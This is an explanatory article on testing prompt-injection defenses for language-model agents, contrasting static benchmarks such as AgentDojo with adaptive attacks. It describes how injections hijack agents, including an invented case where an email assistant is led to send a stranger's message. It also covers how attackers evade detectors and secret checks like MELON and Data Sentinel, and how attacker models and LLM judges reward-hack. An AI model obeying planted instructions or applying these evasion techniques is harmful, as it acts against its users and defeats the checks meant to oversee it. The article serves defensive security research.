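# Adaptive attacks as the standard for testing prompt injection defenses

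## Prompt injection and how defenses against it are tested

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. The attacker puts instructions in text that the software takes in as data, and the model follows them as though the user had given them. In the direct form, the attacker types instructions into the system's own input box to override the developer's. In the indirect form, the attacker plants them in something the system will read later while working for somebody else, such as an email or a web page. *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) was an early paper on the indirect form and used it against real applications. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) notes that OWASP, a nonprofit that ranks software security risks, has put prompt injection at the top of its list every year from 2023 to 2026.

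Researchers and companies have proposed many defenses against prompt injection, and the published results often look excellent, but their value depends on the attacks used in the tests.

### How an agent takes in text

Indirect prompt injection is most damaging against agents. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) defines an agent as an autonomous system built on a language model that observes its environment, keeps track of a task over many turns, plans and carries out sequences of actions, and changes things outside itself by calling tools. A tool is an ordinary function, such as one that searches an inbox or sends an email. The model writes a call in an agreed format, and the surrounding software runs it.

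*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) describes how an agent usually works. A system message sets out the agent's role and tools, and a user message gives the task. The model reasons briefly, then names a tool and its arguments. The software runs the tool and appends the result to the conversation, and the model rereads the whole conversation before choosing its next step. This repeats until the task is done.

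The vulnerability arises when text is appended to the conversation, because a language model takes a single sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Before each step, a chat template flattens the whole conversation into this sequence and puts markers around each part to show whether it came from the developer, the user or a tool. Hofer and colleagues point out that only these markers separate the parts, and that the same machinery inside the model processes everything between them. Unlike a database, which can accept a query and the values it works on through separate channels, a language model receives everything through one.

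A model could in principle learn to give the markers great weight. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) tested how well models do this. It used probes, which are simple classifiers that read from a model's internal state which role the model assigns to a token. It built them from ordinary web text, wrapping identical passages in each of five role markers so that the probes could not rely on style. When applied to injected text, the probes showed that the model internally represented the text as having the role it imitated, regardless of the markers around it, and the model gave the text that role's authority.

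Suppose a woman asks her email assistant when her choir rehearses this week. The model calls the search tool with the word "rehearsal", and the tool returns the choir secretary's notice and a message from a stranger, who put "rehearsal" in the subject line so that a search would find it. The stranger also included a sentence telling any assistant that handles the message to email a remark about flat tenors to a certain address. Both messages enter the token sequence between the markers for tool output. The model can now answer the woman's question, but if it treats the stranger's sentence as an instruction, it first writes a call to the email tool, and the software sends the remark. The model then tells the woman that rehearsal is on Thursday at seven.

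She sees a correct answer and has no reason to look in her sent folder. The stranger needed only her email address. If the assistant had access to a bank account, the same steps could move money. Researchers call the question about the choir the user task and the remark about the tenors the injection task. The attack succeeds if the assistant carries out the injection task, even if it also completes the user task.

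Prompt injection and jailbreaking, which people often confuse, differ in who attacks whom. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get the model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse, such as instructions for a weapon, whereas in an indirect injection someone else attacks the user through the model. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which attacked twelve published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection, adds that jailbreaks mostly concern content harmful to the public, while injections harm particular people by leaking their data or acting in their name. Training a model to refuse harmful requests gives limited protection against injection, because the injected request can be for something the model is meant to do. An email assistant is supposed to send emails, so a stranger's request to send one is objectionable only because it didn't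 come from the user.

### Types of defense

The easiest defense to implement is prompting, in which the developer adds text to the model's input to keep the model on the user's task. Some versions put delimiters around tool output and tell the model to ignore any instructions between them. Another version, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the tool output.

Some defenses train the model itself. The developer fine-tunes it on simulated injections to answer the user's request instead of the planted one, often with a separate message type for untrusted text so that the model can distinguish that text from the user's instructions.

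A detector is a separate model, often a small classifier, that reads incoming text and flags or removes anything that looks like an injection. In some setups, a single flag stops the agent's whole run.

Secret checks rely on something the attacker presumably does not know. MELON, for example, runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with a dummy request to summarize the tool outputs. If a tool call from the first run appears again, MELON flags it as coming from the data.

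System-level defenses restrict what the agent may do, whatever the text it reads says. In a simple version that Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, call a tool filter, the agent picks its tools before it sees any outside text, so an assistant that picked only the inbox search for the choir question would have no means of sending mail. (Chen and colleagues use "system-level" more loosely and include detectors and defensive prompts.)

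### A standard test

Many defense papers report results on AgentDojo, a benchmark built by Debenedetti and colleagues. It simulates an office suite with email and calendar, a Slack workspace, a bank and a travel agency, each stocked with invented data that the agent's tools can read and change. The first version paired each of its 97 user tasks with each injection task for the same setting, which made 629 test cases; the version that Chen and colleagues used has 949. One banking case pairs a user's request to pay a bill with an injection that tries to make the agent send as much money as possible to the attacker's account. The injection is placed where an outsider could plausibly write, such as the body of an email. When the agent has finished, a short program inspects the simulated accounts and inboxes to check whether the agent carried out the user's task and the injected one. Debenedetti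 and colleagues chose a program over an LLM judge, a language model that scores the outcome, because an injection good enough to hijack the agent might hijack the judge too. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) used AgentDojo to test 13 models from six providers in all four settings.

The wording of the injection usually comes from a template that stays the same while the task inserted into it changes from case to case. AgentDojo includes several templates, and Chen and colleagues chose "important instructions" because it had the highest success rate on the benchmark's public leaderboard and in their own tests. It presents the injection task as a message to the model that needs attention before the original request.

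Such a test measures attack success rate (ASR) and utility. ASR is the share of test cases in which the agent carries out the injection task, here with one attempt per case. If the attacker gets k attempts at each case, ASR@k is the share in which at least one succeeds. Utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes with no attack present. Some papers also report utility under attack, the share of test cases in which the agent still does what the user wanted.

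Results from Chen and colleagues show that ASR can be badly misleading when read without utility. They tested three versions of Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta: one undefended, one trained with an earlier recipe called SecAlign, and one trained with their own revision, Meta-SecAlign. All three used prompt sandwiching.

| Llama-3.3-70B on AgentDojo | Utility | Utility under attack | ASR per case |
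|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 59.8% | 43.4% | 14.7% |
| SecAlign | 6.2% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 84.5% | 79.5% | 1.9% |

SecAlign's agent got a perfect score while doing almost nothing. Its training examples always placed the simulated injection at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whichever instruction came last, which in AgentDojo was often the user's own request. Meta-SecAlign varied the position and had the model write its own training answers. Its utility is higher than the undefended model's, though Chen and colleagues caution that the gain is specific to this Llama model, which without the training often failed to produce a usable tool call or got stuck repeating itself. A reader would normally judge the defense's strength by the fall in ASR, from about 140 of the 949 cases to about 18.

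A low attack success rate (ASR) can have causes other than an effective defense. Debenedetti and colleagues found in 2024 that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, probably because weaker models failed to complete the injected task even when they followed the injection. Small changes in an attack's wording also affect the ASR. A template that addressed "the model" and "the user" succeeded against GPT-4o in 45.8% of cases, but in only 23.7% when it called the model Claude.

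### Static and adaptive attacks

The "important instructions" template is a static attack because its wording is fixed before the test and does not change in response to the defense. An adaptive attack is designed for the particular defense under test, or found by a search that responds to that defense. For example, a person who learns that a detector reacts to commanding language might rewrite the injection as a polite note. A program might instead try one wording, observe how far the agent went along with it, and revise. Both attacks target the complete system, model and defense together.

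Debenedetti and colleagues adapted their attack about as little as possible. For each case, they used whichever of four ready-made wordings worked best, which raised the success rate by another 10%. Papers differ on how much an attack must be tailored to count as adaptive. Chen and colleagues call a standard gradient attack adaptive when they run it against their defended model, because it optimizes the injection on that model's weights. Nasr and colleagues accept that some defense papers run such optimizers, but object that these papers use generic algorithms from earlier work without tailoring them to the defense being tested.

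How an attacker can adapt depends on what they can observe, and Nasr and colleagues separate three levels of access:

- White-box access means the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which show how a small change to the input would shift the output.
- With black-box access to output probabilities, the attacker can submit any input and see how likely the model considered each possible next token. A failed injection that made the wanted tool call somewhat more likely is then recognizable as progress.
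- With black-box access to text only, the attacker sees what the model wrote and, if the target is an agent, typically which tools it called. Outsiders attacking a commercial model through its public interface are usually in this position.

At every level there is also a query budget, the number of times the attacker may run the target while preparing the attack.

An attacker can know a system's design without having access to the model's weights. In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher must remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Security researchers have generalized this into Kerckhoffs's principle, which is to assume that the attacker knows how the system works. For agents, Hofer and colleagues interpret this to include knowing the prompt templates, the format of tool calls and the tool descriptions. Chen and colleagues likewise assume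 that the attacker knows the chat template and the legitimate prompt but cannot alter trusted messages.

Many real attackers will know less than this. The assumption is still useful because designs leak or appear in published papers, and a defense that works only while its design is secret can stop working without its owner noticing. Under the principle, a check may still depend on a secret random value drawn afresh for each run, which serves as the key, but not on attackers being unaware of the check.

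The assumption that the attacker knows what the user will ask for is harder to justify, because someone who plants text on a public web page usually cannot know what task will bring an agent there. Hofer and colleagues therefore treat this knowledge as a separate axis. At one end, the attacker knows the exact request and the files involved and optimizes the injection for that case. At the other end, the attacker needs a universal injection, meant to work across many user tasks, and prepares it on a sample of likely tasks.

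Static and adaptive tests of the same defense can give very different results. AgentDojo's static attack succeeds against Meta-SecAlign 2% of the time. Nasr and colleagues reached 96% with an adaptive search, in which a language model writes injections and revises them based on the agent's responses. The two figures come from different tests. The search ran on 80 cases from three of AgentDojo's four settings, with up to 800 queries per case, and a case counted as a success if any attempt worked. On those same 80 cases, the static template succeeds 5% of the time against Meta-SecAlign and 35% of the time against the undefended Llama model. The search succeeds in 100% of cases against the undefended model, compared with 96% against Meta-SecAlign.

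## Why a fixed set of attacks cannot establish robustness

Meta-SecAlign has a low ASR under the static template and a high ASR under the search because the static test measures how the agent responds to only one wording. An attacker can choose any wording, and can do so after seeing which ones fail.

### Static ASR as a lower bound

Let A be the set of all injections open to the attacker, which for an email assistant could be any text that fits in an email. For an injection x and a test case c, let s(x, c) equal 1 if the agent carries out the injection task and 0 if it does not. The attacker needs only one injection that works, so a case counts as broken if s(x, c) = 1 for any x in A. Over N cases, the worst-case ASR is the share of broken cases:

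ASR(A) = (1/N) × Σ_c max_{x ∈ A} s(x, c)

A static benchmark runs a finite list L of injections from A and computes the same formula with L in place of A. Every injection in L is also in A, so the maximum over L cannot exceed the maximum over A, and ASR(L) ≤ ASR(A). The static ASR is therefore a lower bound on the worst-case ASR. A score of 30% shows that an attacker can break at least 30% of the cases. A score of 0% shows that an attacker can break at least 0% of them, which is true of every system. (Agents behave differently from run to run, so strictly s is a probability and a measured score only estimates the bound.)

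*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing image classifiers, defines robustness in the same way. The measure is the worst error that any permitted alteration of an image can cause, averaged over images. The average is easy to estimate from a few hundred images, but the worst error for each image is hard to find because nobody can try every alteration. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random inputs have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, whereas an attacker searches for it deliberately.

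An invented example shows how large the gap can be. Suppose a benchmark has 200 cases and five attack templates, all of which claim urgency and address the reader as an AI model. In 90 cases, at least one template works against the undefended agent, for an attack success rate (ASR) of 45%. A developer then adds a filter that deletes any passage that both claims urgency and addresses an AI model. None of the 1,000 runs now succeeds, so the ASR is 0%.

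An attacker then rewrites the request as a routine office note, with no urgency and no mention of AI. The filter lets it through every time, and the agent acts on it in 60 of the 200 cases, so the worst-case attack success rate is at least 30%. Another rewording works in 50 cases, 20 of them new, which raises the lower bound to 80 cases, or 40%. The defense was just as weak when the benchmark measured 0%. A larger benchmark with the same five templates would not have revealed the weakness, because 2,000 cases would still have given 0%, with a narrower margin of error but only for those templates.

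*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) states as an informal theorem that, for any proposed attack, somebody can build a defense that stops that attack but is still not robust.

### Low scores without robustness

Real defenses can fail in the same way as the invented filter, by reacting to surface features of known attack strings. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends AgentDojo with a language model that rewrites injections according to whether earlier ones succeeded. PIGuard, a classifier built to detect injections, reduced the static ASR to 0.0% on every model tested. With the rewritten injections, the ASR against PIGuard rose to 28.0% on GPT-4o-mini and 4.6% on Gemini-2.5-Flash. Some injections need not look like instructions. If the user asks the agent to do everything on a to-do list, the attacker can write the injection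 as one more item.

Developers often build a defense from examples of known attacks and trust it to generalize. Nasr and colleagues argue that partial generalization, which can be good enough in other uses of machine learning, is worth little in security because real attacks will fall outside the examples. They report that defenses with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

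A low attack success rate can also come from the model underneath the defense. On Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defense installed, Ma and colleagues found that AgentDojo's "important instructions" template succeeded only 0.3% of the time, so any defense added to that model starts with a near-perfect result. With DRIFT, which holds the agent to a plan derived from the user's request, the attack success rate was also 0.3%, while utility fell from 70.2% to 45.6%. DRIFT therefore showed no measurable benefit on this static test, but a reader who saw only the attack success rate with DRIFT installed would think it had worked.

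The 0.3% is not enough to tell why the template fails on Haiku. The model may resist injections in general, or it may ignore this particular template because it is well known. General resistance is possible, since the adaptive search raised the ASR against Haiku with DRIFT only to 1.5%, but DRIFT may account for some of that resistance.

Running the same attack on the undefended model exposes the problem, since a defense cannot lower a 0.3% attack success rate by more than 0.3 points. Carlini and colleagues recommend a similar check for image classifiers, in which the researcher removes the protective components and attacks the remaining model. If the attack still fails, something other than the defense is stopping it. Measuring a defense's effect therefore requires an attack that succeeds on the undefended model.

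### The lesson from image classifiers

The demand for adaptive testing comes from research on adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly, often invisibly, so that a classifier mislabels them. To make one, an attacker usually defines a loss, a number that measures how far the classifier's output is from the attacker's goal, and uses its gradient to adjust the pixels step by step while keeping the total change small.

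Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers. They first used a strong generic attack that ignored the detectors, and six of the ten did significantly worse than their developers had believed. They then designed a loss for each detector to fool the classifier and the detector together. Against these tailored attacks, five detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

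One of the detectors was trained on examples of the generic attack and caught 98.5% of new examples on images of handwritten digits. The tailored attack succeeded every time, and it needed to alter the images only 10% more on average than it would have without the detector.

Carlini and Wagner would have rated another detector far too highly if they had stopped at their first tailored attack. The detector classified an image repeatedly with random parts of the network switched off and flagged the image if the answers varied. It still caught 60% of the images altered by the first attack. They traced the failure to a loss that gradient descent could not minimize well, rewrote the loss, and succeeded 98% of the time. The new attack needed much larger alterations than before, however, and they considered this the only detector of the ten that they had not completely broken.

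By 2018 developers routinely tested against gradient attacks, and new defenses seemed to survive them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defenses from that year's ICLR, a major machine learning conference, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. The developers of all nine claimed that their defenses withstood an attacker with full access to the model, but none had a mathematical proof. Seven defenses relied on what the researchers call obfuscated gradients: adversarial examples still existed, but following the gradient no longer found them, for instance because the defense altered the image at random or passed it through a step that has no gradient. The researchers averaged over the randomness or substituted an approximate gradient, and broke six of the seven completely and one partially. The developers of one defense, which randomly resized and padded each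 image, had called a stronger attack "computationally impossible", but that attack reduced the classifier's accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

The other two defenses were as robust as claimed, so adaptive attacks do not defeat every defense. Both trained the classifier on adversarial examples, and the stronger one generated new examples throughout training by attacking the current version of the model. It kept 47% accuracy under attack.

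Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one created after the defense is completely specified and limited only by the threat model, which is the stated assumptions about what the attacker wants, knows and can do. If the developer later changes the defense, the attack must account for the change.

The 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues turned this into general advice and a checklist. It rejects tests in which the attacker does not know that a defense exists. Carlini and Wagner had included such tests in 2017 only to show that some detectors failed even against such an attacker. They later regretted not saying so explicitly and discouraged other researchers from citing their paper to justify these tests.

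Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of defenses tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They picked thirteen recent defenses from three leading conferences, each to illustrate a different idea. Almost all had already passed adaptive tests run by their own developers, yet Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all thirteen, pushing accuracy well below the published figures and in some cases to zero.

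The developers had often reused an adaptive attack that broke an earlier defense without redesigning it for the new one. In another case, they combined four goals into one loss, although gradient descent was unlikely to satisfy all four at once, and their code left out a standard step of the attack. Tramèr and colleagues used a much simpler attack. They made an image that the classifier mislabeled with high confidence, then moved it back toward the original until it passed both of the detector's checks. Accuracy on one dataset fell to zero, and the detector caught none of the altered images.

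They concluded that people must design adaptive attacks by hand, because no automated tool can evaluate every defense thoroughly. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) qualifies that conclusion by providing evidence that software can do part of the tailoring. It describes a tool that assembles attacks from components of earlier adaptive ones and tests it on 24 defenses. The tool found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack, the leading standard tool, for ten of the models and did about as well or better on the rest.

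### What is different about text

Prompt injection poses the same problem, but the methods that worked on images are much weaker on text. Pixel values can change by tiny amounts, so an attacker can follow the gradient in small steps. Text is made of separate tokens, with nothing halfway between "Thursday" and "Friday", and a small change in wording can shift a model's behavior unpredictably. Nasr and colleagues note that GCG, a widely used gradient attack on language models, takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries in total, to optimize a 20-token suffix.

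People, however, are much better at attacking language models than they were at attacking image classifiers. Simple programs that needed little compute broke image classifier defenses more reliably than any person could, but skilled people routinely beat automated attacks on language models. Nasr and colleagues compare this to ordinary computer security, where people devise most new attacks. A low ASR under an automated attack is therefore weaker evidence of robustness for a language model than for an image classifier, because the ASR under the strongest possible attack may be far higher than the one measured.

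The set A is also harder to specify for prompt injection than for images. Image researchers can agree that no pixel may change by more than 8/255 of its range, and all test against the same set. Nobody has an equivalent rule for which emails an attacker may write. *Position* (2025) argues that, because of such problems, the questions in research on attacks against language models are less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate than those in the earlier work on classifiers.

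Weak defenses may also go unbroken for longer because testing them is expensive. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) cites more than 50 published defenses that adaptive attacks had bypassed in earlier research, but predicts that the same is unlikely to happen to language-model defenses. Large models are expensive to run and current attacks are inefficient, so many researchers will lack the resources or the incentive to test other people's defenses. Nasr and colleagues broke twelve defenses later that year, but their team included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and drew on a contest with over 500 participants. AutoDojo is better evidence against the prediction because it came from a university team. With six rounds of rewriting per injection, the team raised the attack success rate well above its level under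 static attacks for many of the defenses it tested.

### Uses for static tests

Static tests are still useful, most obviously for showing that a defense is weak. They give a lower bound on attack success, so if published strings already break a defense, nobody needs to design a new attack. Carlini and colleagues call resistance to non-adaptive attacks necessary but not sufficient. Tramèr and colleagues likewise consider earlier attacks a useful sanity check, and would put the results in an appendix.

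Static tests also suit regression testing, which checks that an update has not broken something that used to work. A developer who changes an agent every week cannot commission a new attack each time. Because the strings stay the same, a rise in ASR that is too large to be chance must come from the agent. A fall in ASR is harder to interpret, because the developer may have trained the new version on those strings. Fixed strings are also easy to share, whereas Ma and colleagues complain that attacks with a person in the loop, like many of those by Nasr and colleagues, are neither reproducible nor scalable.

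Sometimes a static attack beats an adaptive one. In a few of Ma and colleagues' comparisons, mostly against weak defenses, the adaptive search scored below the fixed template because its final injection had to differ from every injection it started with. Both scores are lower bounds on how often the strongest possible attack would succeed, so a tester gets a tighter bound by counting a test case as broken if either attack succeeds.

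Unsophisticated attackers provide a weaker argument for static tests. Many real attackers may just paste in a string they found online, and Nasr and colleagues grant that detectors are easy to deploy and stop some opportunistic attacks. But a static test measures this protection only if its strings resemble what attackers send, which a benchmark alone cannot establish. Unskilled attackers can also copy a new injection once somebody else has found it. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defense, and that is the right standard for a paper that claims robustness. A static test can still partly inform a company's narrower decision about whether a cheap filter is worth installing.

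### What a failed attack shows

The lower bound applies to adaptive attacks too. A search that tries 800 injections on a case without success has ruled out only those 800 members of A. Because an attacker has to find only one way through, as Athalye and colleagues put it, a defender must show that none exists. Attacks also fail because the people running them make mistakes, as happened with the thirteen defenses. Nasr and colleagues conclude that evaluators can do no more than try hard to break a defense and fail.

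Researchers can still give reasons to think that a failed attack came close to the worst case. One of the thirteen defenses used detectors trained on adversarial examples, and Tramèr and colleagues at first expected it to be robust. Their attack reduced its accuracy from 30% to 11% in one version and from 55% to 37% in another. They doubted that anyone could lower these figures much further, because both the defense and their attack were simple. Doubling the number of steps and restarting from ten random points also lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point. The attack therefore probably didn't just stop too early, though a different kind of attack might still do better.

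A proof would give more assurance. Carlini and colleagues prefer provable defenses where they exist, but the proofs available in 2019 covered only small alterations to the specific images tested. For agents, the case for some system-level defenses rests on their design. Ma and colleagues argue that CaMeL and their own system, ROPE, are immune to reworded injections when their policies are correctly specified, because both track where information came from and do not depend on how the text is phrased. An attacker can still look for mistakes in the policies.

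## The loop that adaptive attacks share

An adaptive attack can be a program that swaps tokens by following a gradient, or a person typing into a text box. Nasr and colleagues describe both as the same loop of four steps. The attacker proposes some injections, scores them by running the target, selects the promising ones, and updates whatever will produce the next batch. In pseudocode:

```
pool = starting injections
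while query budget remains:
    candidates = PROPOSE(pool)
    for each x in candidates:
        feedback[x] = run the target on content that contains x
        score[x]    = SCORE(feedback[x])
    kept = SELECT(pool + candidates, using score)
    pool, PROPOSE = UPDATE(kept, score, feedback)
return the highest-scoring injection in pool
```

Each run passes through the defense, which therefore affects every score even if the attacker does not know it exists.

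The stranger who wants an email assistant to send a remark about flat tenors now practices on their own copy of the assistant, which has a detector in front of it. They rate each result from 1 to 10.

In the first round, the stranger proposes two injections. The first is a blunt order to send the remark. The detector deletes it, the assistant reports only that rehearsal is on Thursday, and the injection scores 1. The second is a casual note mentioning that the remark still has to go out. The assistant reports the rehearsal time and adds that somebody seems to want a message sent, so the note scores 4. The stranger keeps the note and concludes that orders do not get through.

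In the second round, the stranger tries two revisions of the note. The first is longer and explains more, but the assistant responds with only a summary, so it scores 3. The second makes the remark part of the rehearsal arrangements. The assistant offers to send it and asks for an address, so this version scores 7. In the third round, the stranger adds the address to the second version. The assistant sends the email, and the search ends after five queries.

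The four main families of attack fill in the steps differently:

| Step | Gradient | Search | Reinforcement learning | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propose | Use gradients to pick token swaps | A language model rewrites earlier injections | An attacker model writes injections | A person writes or edits an injection |
| Score | Loss on the output the attacker wants | The agent's response, often with a judge's rating | A reward computed from the target's response | The person watches the run and sees whether it worked |
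| Select | Keep the best swaps | Keep high-scoring injections, often with some variety | Favor attempts with high rewards | Keep the most promising attempts |
| Update | Put the swaps into the text | Revise the pool of past attempts | Change the attacker model's weights | Rethink the approach |

The families differ most in what they keep from one round to the next. A gradient attack keeps the edited text, and a search keeps a record of past attempts. Reinforcement learning trains the attacker model on what worked, so the model can then write injections for new cases without a fresh search. Nasr and colleagues hold that a defense is not robust if an adaptive attack from any family breaks it.

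### What the attacker can observe

The simplest feedback is whether the agent carried out the injection task. Some attackers get even less. Ma and colleagues point out that an attacker who tries to redirect payments can count the payments that arrive but cannot learn how many attempts failed.

An attacker learns more from the agent's text and tool calls, as the stranger did. In Hofer and colleagues' search attack, the attacker model received the agent's full reply after each attempt, any tool calls, a numerical score, and standard guidance that depended on the score. Competitors in the contest run by Nasr and colleagues could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as they happened.

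A detector's confidence score rates how likely a passage is to be an injection. If the detector blocks one injection at 0.99 and another at 0.60, the verdicts are the same, but the scores show that the second came closer to passing. Nasr and colleagues gave their search attack this score as well as the verdict. A commercial product may hide the score, but an attacker who runs a copy of a publicly released detector can read that detector's score directly.

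Output probabilities can reveal progress even when an attempt fails. For their reinforcement-learning attacks, Nasr and colleagues used perplexity, a closely related measure that is lower when a model assigns a text higher probability. They did not find log-probabilities useful for their search attack on agents. Instead, they used the agent's output as feedback and had a separate language model turn it into a rating from 1 to 10.

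Yes-or-no feedback is of little help to an attacker when successes are rare. Suppose an injection works only if it passes a detector, gets the agent to act, and leads to a tool call with the right address, and that one candidate in 20 manages each of these, independently of the others. Then only one in 20³, or 8,000, manages all three. An attacker with 800 queries has about a 90% chance of failing every time, since (1 − 1/8,000)^800 ≈ 0.90. Every failure looks the same, so the attacker cannot tell which injections to keep or what to change. Nasr and colleagues say that a binary score essentially turns the attack into a random search. If the attacker could see which of the three parts had worked, it could solve them one at a time, in about 20 tries each, or 60 in all.

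That calculation assumes that improving one part does not worsen another, which is often false for text. Ma and colleagues tested richer feedback on a GPT-4o-mini agent protected by the detector PIGuard. They gave the attacker model PIGuard's scores and told it whether the filter had removed each failed injection or the agent had ignored it. The ASR per case fell from 28.0% to 23.4%. They attribute the drop to the attacker model concentrating on passing the filter and writing injections that were worse at influencing the agent. They ran each configuration only once, so chance may account for some of the drop.

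Ma and colleagues reached the 28.0% by turning yes-or-no outcomes into a graded score. They place the same injection where agents working on several user tasks will read it, then count the tasks in which it succeeds. This score also suits an attacker who needs a universal injection.

Pooling does not help if every candidate scores zero. Ma and colleagues therefore start with injections from existing attacks, and if none of these works, they tell the attacker model to try a kind of injection not yet on the list. They also left out AgentDojo's office suite, because in 52.9% of its cases the agents in their preliminary tests completed neither the user task nor the injection task. A search there would have used many of its attempts on cases where no wording could succeed.

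### Three meanings of "adaptive"

Papers use the word "adaptive" for at least three practices, which change different parts of the loop.

An attack is adaptive in the weakest sense when someone runs a generic optimizer against the defended system. The gradient attack that Chen and colleagues ran on Meta-SecAlign is adaptive in this sense, and so is AutoDojo. AutoDojo's attacker model has information from public literature about the broad types of defense that exist, but not about which one is installed. It still adapts, because injections that fail against the installed defense score poorly and rank lower. Neither the proposals nor the scoring rule has been written for that defense.

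A stronger attacker uses knowledge of how the defense works to propose injections. Nasr and colleagues measured the difference on MELON, the secret check that reruns the agent with a dummy request for a summary. With Llama-3.3-70B as the agent, their search reached an ASR of 76% per case without knowledge of MELON, by finding injections that happened to work only in the first run. They then gave the attacker model full knowledge of MELON's paper and code. The model soon wrote conditional injections, which asked for the malicious action during the user's real task and for something harmless during a summary. The ASR rose to 95%.

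The third practice is to rewrite the objective itself. Data Sentinel, another defense that relies on a secret check, asks a second model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text. If the key does not come back, Data Sentinel treats the text as an injection. An attacker therefore has to take over the main model while leaving the second model able to repeat the key. A generic score covers only the first of these. Nasr and colleagues scored each injection x on both, with PPL standing for perplexity and lower values being better:

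L(x) = PPL_main(attacker's target text) + 1.5 × PPL_second(secret key)

An injection that hijacks the main model but disrupts the second one now gets a poor score. Carlini and Wagner had similarly written losses to fool an image classifier and its detector together. Against Data Sentinel, the attack's scores were uniformly low until, partway through training, the attacker model produced a few injections that partly got past the check. It then improved them rapidly.

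An evaluation can combine all three practices. In their reinforcement-learning experiments, Nasr and colleagues also gave the attacker model the methodology section of each defense's paper. A defense that survives an "adaptive attack" in the first sense may have faced an attacker that had no information about it, so readers need to know what the attacker model received and what its score measured.

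### High scores without success

An attack's score only approximates what the attacker wants, so a search can find injections that raise the score without achieving the goal. Researchers call this reward hacking. Nasr and colleagues ran into it when they attacked StruQ, a defense that trains a model to keep instructions and data apart. The attacker had to make the defended model output a fixed phrase, and the score depended on the probability the model assigned to that phrase. The attacker model learned to repeat a string many times, because language models tend to continue a repetition. The score rose because of this general tendency, so the increase gave little information about StruQ.

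An LLM judge creates a similar problem. Hofer and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to rate injections during their search and then compared its verdicts with AgentDojo's state checks, the short programs that inspect the simulated accounts after a run. The judge's recall, the share of real successes that it marked as successes, was 100%. Its precision, the share of its claimed successes that were real, was much lower:

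| Agent under attack | Recall | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 52.3% | 53.1% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 29.4% | 85.9% |

The accuracy on GPT-5 looks good only because most attacks on it failed and the judge correctly labeled most of those as failures. The figures imply that, of every 100 attacks on GPT-5, about 6 succeeded, but the judge labeled 20 as successes. On Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, about 51 succeeded and the judge labeled 98 as successes. If Hofer and colleagues had used the judge's verdicts to calculate ASR, they would have more than tripled the true figure for GPT-5 and roughly doubled it for Qwen3-4B.

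Some of these errors follow from the judge's instructions. It scored only the agent's first response and was instructed to give high scores if the agent had taken any step toward the attacker's goal or committed to it. An agent that promised to send an email and then got the address wrong could still score high. Such generous scoring helps guide a search because it separates near misses from complete failures, but it does not measure completed attacks.

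*ATTCK-R* (2026), a paper on jailbreaks, distinguishes two ways in which a judge's errors do damage: they misdirect the attacker during the search, and they distort the ASR reported afterward. For the second it gives a formula. Let α be the share of failed attacks that the judge wrongly counts as successes and β the share of successful attacks that it misses. Then:

observed ASR = (1 − β) × true ASR + α × (1 − true ASR)

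*ATTCK-R* compared its judge with human labels on 279 samples. The judge wrongly flagged 15 of 157 harmless responses and missed 18 of 122 violations, so its false positive rate α is about 9.6% and its false negative rate β is about 14.8%. At those rates, a true ASR of 50% would be measured as 47%, because the two kinds of error nearly cancel. A true ASR of 5% would be measured as 13%, and a true ASR of 0% as 9.6%. False positives therefore matter most for strong defenses, where almost every attack fails.

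Repeated attempts make this worse. Suppose a case counts as broken when the judge flags any of k attempts. If all k failed and the judge's errors are independent, the chance of a false success is 1 − (1 − α)^k. With the same α, it reaches 63% after ten attempts. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found this effect in the Best-of-N attack, which submits up to 10,000 slightly altered versions of a harmful request and keeps the response that a judge scores as most harmful. In one comparison of jailbreak attacks, Best-of-N had the highest ASR, but multiplying each attack's ASR by the judge's precision moved it to last place.

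Checking a judge against human labels beforehand may not be enough, because attacks can change the kind of text it evaluates. *A Coin Flip for Safety* compared four safety judges with human labels on responses from four models under several attacks. On a sample split evenly between harmful and harmless responses, the judges did only slightly better than chance. This understates their accuracy on ordinary output, because people labeled only responses that another automated judge had already flagged, which removed most of the obvious refusals. The result is more relevant to precision, which concerns only flagged responses. Combining judges did not solve the problem, because on some requests they agreed almost unanimously on the wrong label.

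### Checking that successes are real

An attack's success is sometimes easier to check on an agent than on a chatbot, because many injection tasks leave a trace that a state check can find, such as an email in the sent folder. State checks can still be wrong. In the contest run by Nasr and colleagues, the automatic evaluation sometimes failed, and human judges ruled on submissions that competitors appealed. A state check is also hard to write for an injection meant to slant the agent's advice, because the only evidence is the text of the answer.

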